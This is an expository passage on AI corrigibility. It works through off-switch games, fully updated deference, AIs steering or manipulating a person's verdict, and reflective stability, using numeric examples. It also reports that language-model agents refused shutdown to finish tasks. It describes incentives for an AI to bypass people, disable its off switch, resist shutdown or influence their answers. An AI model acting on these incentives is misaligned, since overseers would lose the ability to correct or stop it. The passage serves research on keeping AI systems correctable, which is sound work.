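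Designers could make an AI less certain than its evidence warrants so that it keeps asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes the AI less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

### When each knows something the other doesn't

Alice knew everything relevant about the hotel, but people often know less than their AI. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show that an AI may then have reason to bypass even a perfectly rational person. In their example, an AI has some code that would delete files for someone. She alone knows whether her computer runs the old or the new operating system, and the AI alone knows which one the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

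| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| She has the old system | 3 | −5 |
| She has the new system | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always asks "Shall I run it?", she should refuse on the old system, where running the code averages −1, and agree on the new one, where it averages 2, for an overall average of 1. They do better if the AI runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. She can then infer from the question that the code is new, so she refuses on the old system and agrees on the new one. The average rises to 7/4.

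If the AI can tell the human everything it has seen, it can always defer without any loss. But Garber and colleagues prove that allowing the AI just one more message can change it from always deferring to almost never deferring.

A small example shows how this can happen. Marta's AI has received an invitation for Saturday and knows what it is for. Only Marta knows how she feels. All nine combinations are equally likely, and accepting has these values:

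| | Hike | Concert | Dinner |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is ill | −3 | −3 | −1 |
| She wants to be indoors | −2 | 4 | 3 |
| She wants fresh air | 4 | −2 | 3 |

If the AI can only ask "Shall I accept?", it does best to ask every time. Marta says yes unless she is ill, and the average is 10/9. If the AI can mark its question red or blue, the best plan is to use red for hikes and blue for concerts, so that Marta can accept each only when it suits her. That leaves no colour for dinners, which the AI accepts without asking. The average is then 13/9. If the AI asked about dinners in red too, Marta couldn't tell them from hikes, and the average would fall to 12/9. With a third colour, the AI would ask every time again, and the average would be 14/9.

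In these examples, the person is better off when the AI asks less. Garber and colleagues add that the payoffs may leave out something she cares about, such as staying in control.

AIs that would each defer alone can also fail to defer when they act together. In an example from Agrawal and colleagues, two AIs with the same manager each control an advertising campaign. Each expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48. With a standard deviation and a *β* of 1, the threshold for deferring is 0.5, so each would ask if the other were off. If both campaigns run, they share a budget. When one AI launches its campaign, the other expects −0.10 from launching too and −0.18 from asking, because the manager might then run only the first AI's campaign, which the second considers harmful. So both launch without asking. Agrawal and colleagues prove that this can't happen when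 the value of both actions together is the sum of their separate values. A person with a hundred AI assistants would therefore have to check how their tasks interact as well as how each behaves alone.

### An AI with nothing left to learn

In the hotel example, Rob can learn what Alice wants only by asking her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an AI with another source of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. Suppose Rob could read Alice's old messages and would then be wrong about the hotel with probability *f*. By the earlier calculation, deciding from the messages is worth 40.5 − 41*f*, so Rob should prefer that to asking whenever *f* is smaller than *e*. Once Rob has learned everything it can, it has no reason to ask.

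Alignment researchers call this the problem of *fully updated deference*. It can give an AI reason to resist before it has learned anything. Suppose an AI considers three goals equally likely to be the one people want it to pursue. The result is worth 10 if it pursues the right goal and 0 if it pursues a wrong one. If people switch it off and pursue the right goal themselves, the result is worth 6.

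| What the AI does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Guesses the goal | 3.3 |
| Lets people switch it off | 6 |
| Avoids the switch, studies people, then pursues the right goal | 10 |

The AI would accept being switched off if it could only guess what people would choose after longer thought, but not if it expects to find out. People would probably restart an improved version, which might raise the value of switching it off from 6 to 9, but the AI would still prefer to stay on.

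The AI accepts being switched off only because it thinks that people's behaviour reflects the right goal. If designers made it believe that it couldn't learn the goal by watching people, it would lose that reason to defer. A contributor to the online discussion *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* doesn't find the problem very compelling, but agrees that uncertainty about the goal matters only while there is something left to learn.

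Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a dispute about this between Yudkowsky's organisation, MIRI, and Russell's research centre at Berkeley, CHAI. Defenders of Russell's approach can reply that an AI which has really learned what people want doesn't need an off switch. That is true if the right goal was among the possibilities the AI started with. If it wasn't, no amount of evidence will lead the AI to it, and people want an off switch mainly for such cases. In the post's example, an AI plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It is unsure about the colour, so it has a reason to ask about that, but not about the paperclips.

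### When the verdict defines the goal

So far, the person's answer has been evidence about what is better for her. On the constitutive reading, the AI's incentives depend on whether the verdict that settles this belongs to a hypothetical deliberation or to the one that takes place. Suppose Marta picks the school, but her AI is confident that the publisher is right:

| What makes a job right for Marta | What the AI does | Can it change which job is right by persuading her? |
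|---|---|---|
| Facts about her and the jobs | May sign with the publisher | No |
| The verdict of a hypothetical deliberation | May sign with the publisher | No |
| The verdict she actually reaches | Signs with the school | Yes |

The verdict that ideal deliberation would reach is a fixed fact, so the AI can become confident about it and stop deferring to Marta. Suppose the AI starts out 95% sure that ideal deliberation would favour the publisher, and Marta's actual verdicts match the ideal one 80% of the time. After she picks the school, the AI is still 83% sure of the publisher, and it will overrule her if its only goal is to match the ideal verdict.

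If her actual verdict defines the goal, the AI can't know better than she does, and it has no verdict to follow until she finishes thinking. This avoids the problem of fully updated deference, but it also makes even her worst mistakes correct by definition and gives the AI a reason to influence her verdict.

### Steering the verdict

Suppose the AI scores 1 if Marta gets the job she settles on and 0 otherwise. Left to herself, she has a 70% chance of settling on the publisher and a 30% chance of settling on the school. There is a 40% chance that the publisher will withdraw its offer, but the school's offer is safe. If the AI leaves the choice to her, its expected score is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.72. If it praises the school until she is certain to choose it, its score is 1.

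Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, lists subtler ways an AI could influence people's answers. It could choose whom to ask, ask when people are tired, or use leading questions. People also react differently to diverting a train so that it kills one person than to pushing someone in front of it, so an AI could pick whichever version gets the answer that suits its goals.

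Armstrong analyses the incentive with an AI that can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. The AI thinks it is equally likely that it should value cakes or deaths. It can ask first, and will then value only whichever one it is told to value. If it judges its later actions by its present mixed values, each cake or death counts for one half. Asking leads to one cake or three deaths with equal probability, which has an expected value of 1. Causing three deaths without asking has a value of 1.5, so the AI does that instead.

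This mistake is easy to correct. If the AI judges each result by the values that are right in that case, asking is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2, and it asks. But suppose it can foresee that the answer will be "cake". Asking is then worth 1. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, which it counts as 1.5 because it is still undecided. It therefore avoids a question whose answer it already knows. If it could make three cakes but cause only one death, it would seek the answer instead.

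Armstrong's remedy is to require that no action can change the AI's expected probability that a given goal is right:

E[P(*u* is right) after action *a*] = P(*u* is right), for every goal *u* and action *a*.

He calls this *conservation of expected ethics*, and it resembles the condition of trust that Marta's later ratings had to meet. An AI that foresees the answer "cake" must already believe that answer. Similarly, Marta's AI would give the publisher a 0.7 chance of being the right job no matter what it persuaded her to say. Steering her to the school would be worth only 0.3, compared with 0.72 for leaving her alone.

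The condition isn't sufficient. Suppose the AI can produce three of either cakes or deaths but only one of the other, and it will learn which is which. If asked, a reliable source would also tell it that the right one is whichever is harder to produce. This favours neither cakes nor deaths on average. But an AI that asks will produce one thing it knows is right, worth 1, while an AI that doesn't ask will produce three of a kind that has an even chance of being right, for an expected value of 1.5. The AI therefore expects to do better by not asking. To prevent this, Armstrong requires the equation to hold given any further fact, such as that deaths are easier to produce.

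Under these conditions, the AI treats Marta's verdict as evidence about something it can't influence. That removes the incentive to steer her but allows the AI to become confident enough to overrule her. Designers could require both that Marta actually approve and that the AI predict she would have approved without its influence. If either test failed, the AI would fall back on a safe default. This seems better than relying on one test, but the AI would need a good model of how Marta would judge if it had never influenced her.

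Armstrong also describes an *indifferent* AI, which pursues one goal before a change and another afterwards. It neither gains nor loses by the change, because its designers in effect compensate it for whatever it would lose. When it foresees the answer "cake", the compensation is 0.5. The AI therefore has no reason to avoid the question, but it also has no reason to stop somebody else from misleading Marta. Armstrong suggests using indifferent AIs as a starting point for AIs that want to learn.

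An AI sometimes influences people because it has no better way to learn from them. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) prove that if a person decides only by immediate outcomes, an assistant may need to interfere with what she observes to learn her preferences. This incentive disappears if she can tell the assistant her preferences. But they also show that random errors in people's choices can create an incentive to interfere.

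### Whether reflection would unsettle deference

An AI that defers today might stop deferring after thinking about why it defers. A property of an AI is *reflectively stable* if the AI would keep it when given the choice to modify itself.

Whether an AI would go on deferring depends largely on why it defers. Suppose Rob's designers have trained it always to ask, and it estimates that it misreads 2% of answers. For a hotel with the range from −10 to 90, asking leaves Alice 0.32 worse off on average than booking at once. If Rob asks only for her sake, reflection gives it a reason to stop. If it also values asking in itself, by more than 0.32, it will continue. Designers could go further and rank deference above every other aim. Agrawal and colleagues mention a design with ranked objectives and proofs of corrigibility.

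Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, argue that AIs may become less able to leave such matters unexamined as they get better at long tasks. A good planner has to notice when a plan is failing and reconsider the aims behind it. Rob's plan might run from "help Alice" through "ask before booking" to "phone her now". Lucassen and colleagues suggest that capable AIs will reconsider an aim in nearly every case where doing so would change their next step. If Rob would abandon "ask before booking" on reflection, this habit would lead it to do so.

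They looked for early signs of this in four language models. In one experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 solved quadratic equations, starting with a method chosen to fail. The researchers interrupted them at intervals to ask whether they should change approach. GPT-4 became noticeably more likely to say yes just before it switched, but GPT-3.5-turbo did not. In a second experiment, which added GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o, the models looked for the best-paying of three gambling machines, and the results showed no obvious trend with capability.

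In the third experiment, researchers asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to choose between pairs of cards from the game Dominion, and looked for circular preferences. They then asked each model whether to remove each cycle. GPT-3.5-turbo kept some of its cycles. GPT-4 had fewer and removed all of them under all six wordings of the question, including those that asked whether to keep the cycle.

This is weak evidence about deference. All four models are now several generations old. Most people would also advise a card player to remove a cycle, whereas an AI can defer to someone without being inconsistent. Lucassen and colleagues say better models may be either approaching stable preferences that include deference or on the way to losing that deference.

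Agrawal and colleagues cite more direct evidence. Researchers observed language-model agents refusing to shut down so that they could finish a task, even when explicitly told to allow shutdown. So instructions don't always secure deference. But these cases don't show that reflection undermined it, since the agents may never have been disposed to defer. A better test would be to take a current model that reliably defers, have it examine its reasons for deferring over a long task, and check whether it still defers afterwards.

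The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed a safeguard that relies on incomplete preferences. The AI would have preferences only between courses of events of the same length. It would then not rank being switched off early against running for longer, and a small improvement to either wouldn't change that, just as €20 didn't settle Marta's choice of job. Such an AI would have no preference for staying on that would lead it to use resources to disable its off switch. Lucassen and colleagues note that this pattern would have to carry over from training to new situations extremely reliably. The AI would also have to keep the pattern after reflecting on its preferences. If it filled every gap in them as readily as GPT-4 removed cycles, the protection would be lost. But the money-pump arguments against gaps need more assumptions than those against cycles, so a reflective AI has less reason to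 fill gaps than to remove cycles.
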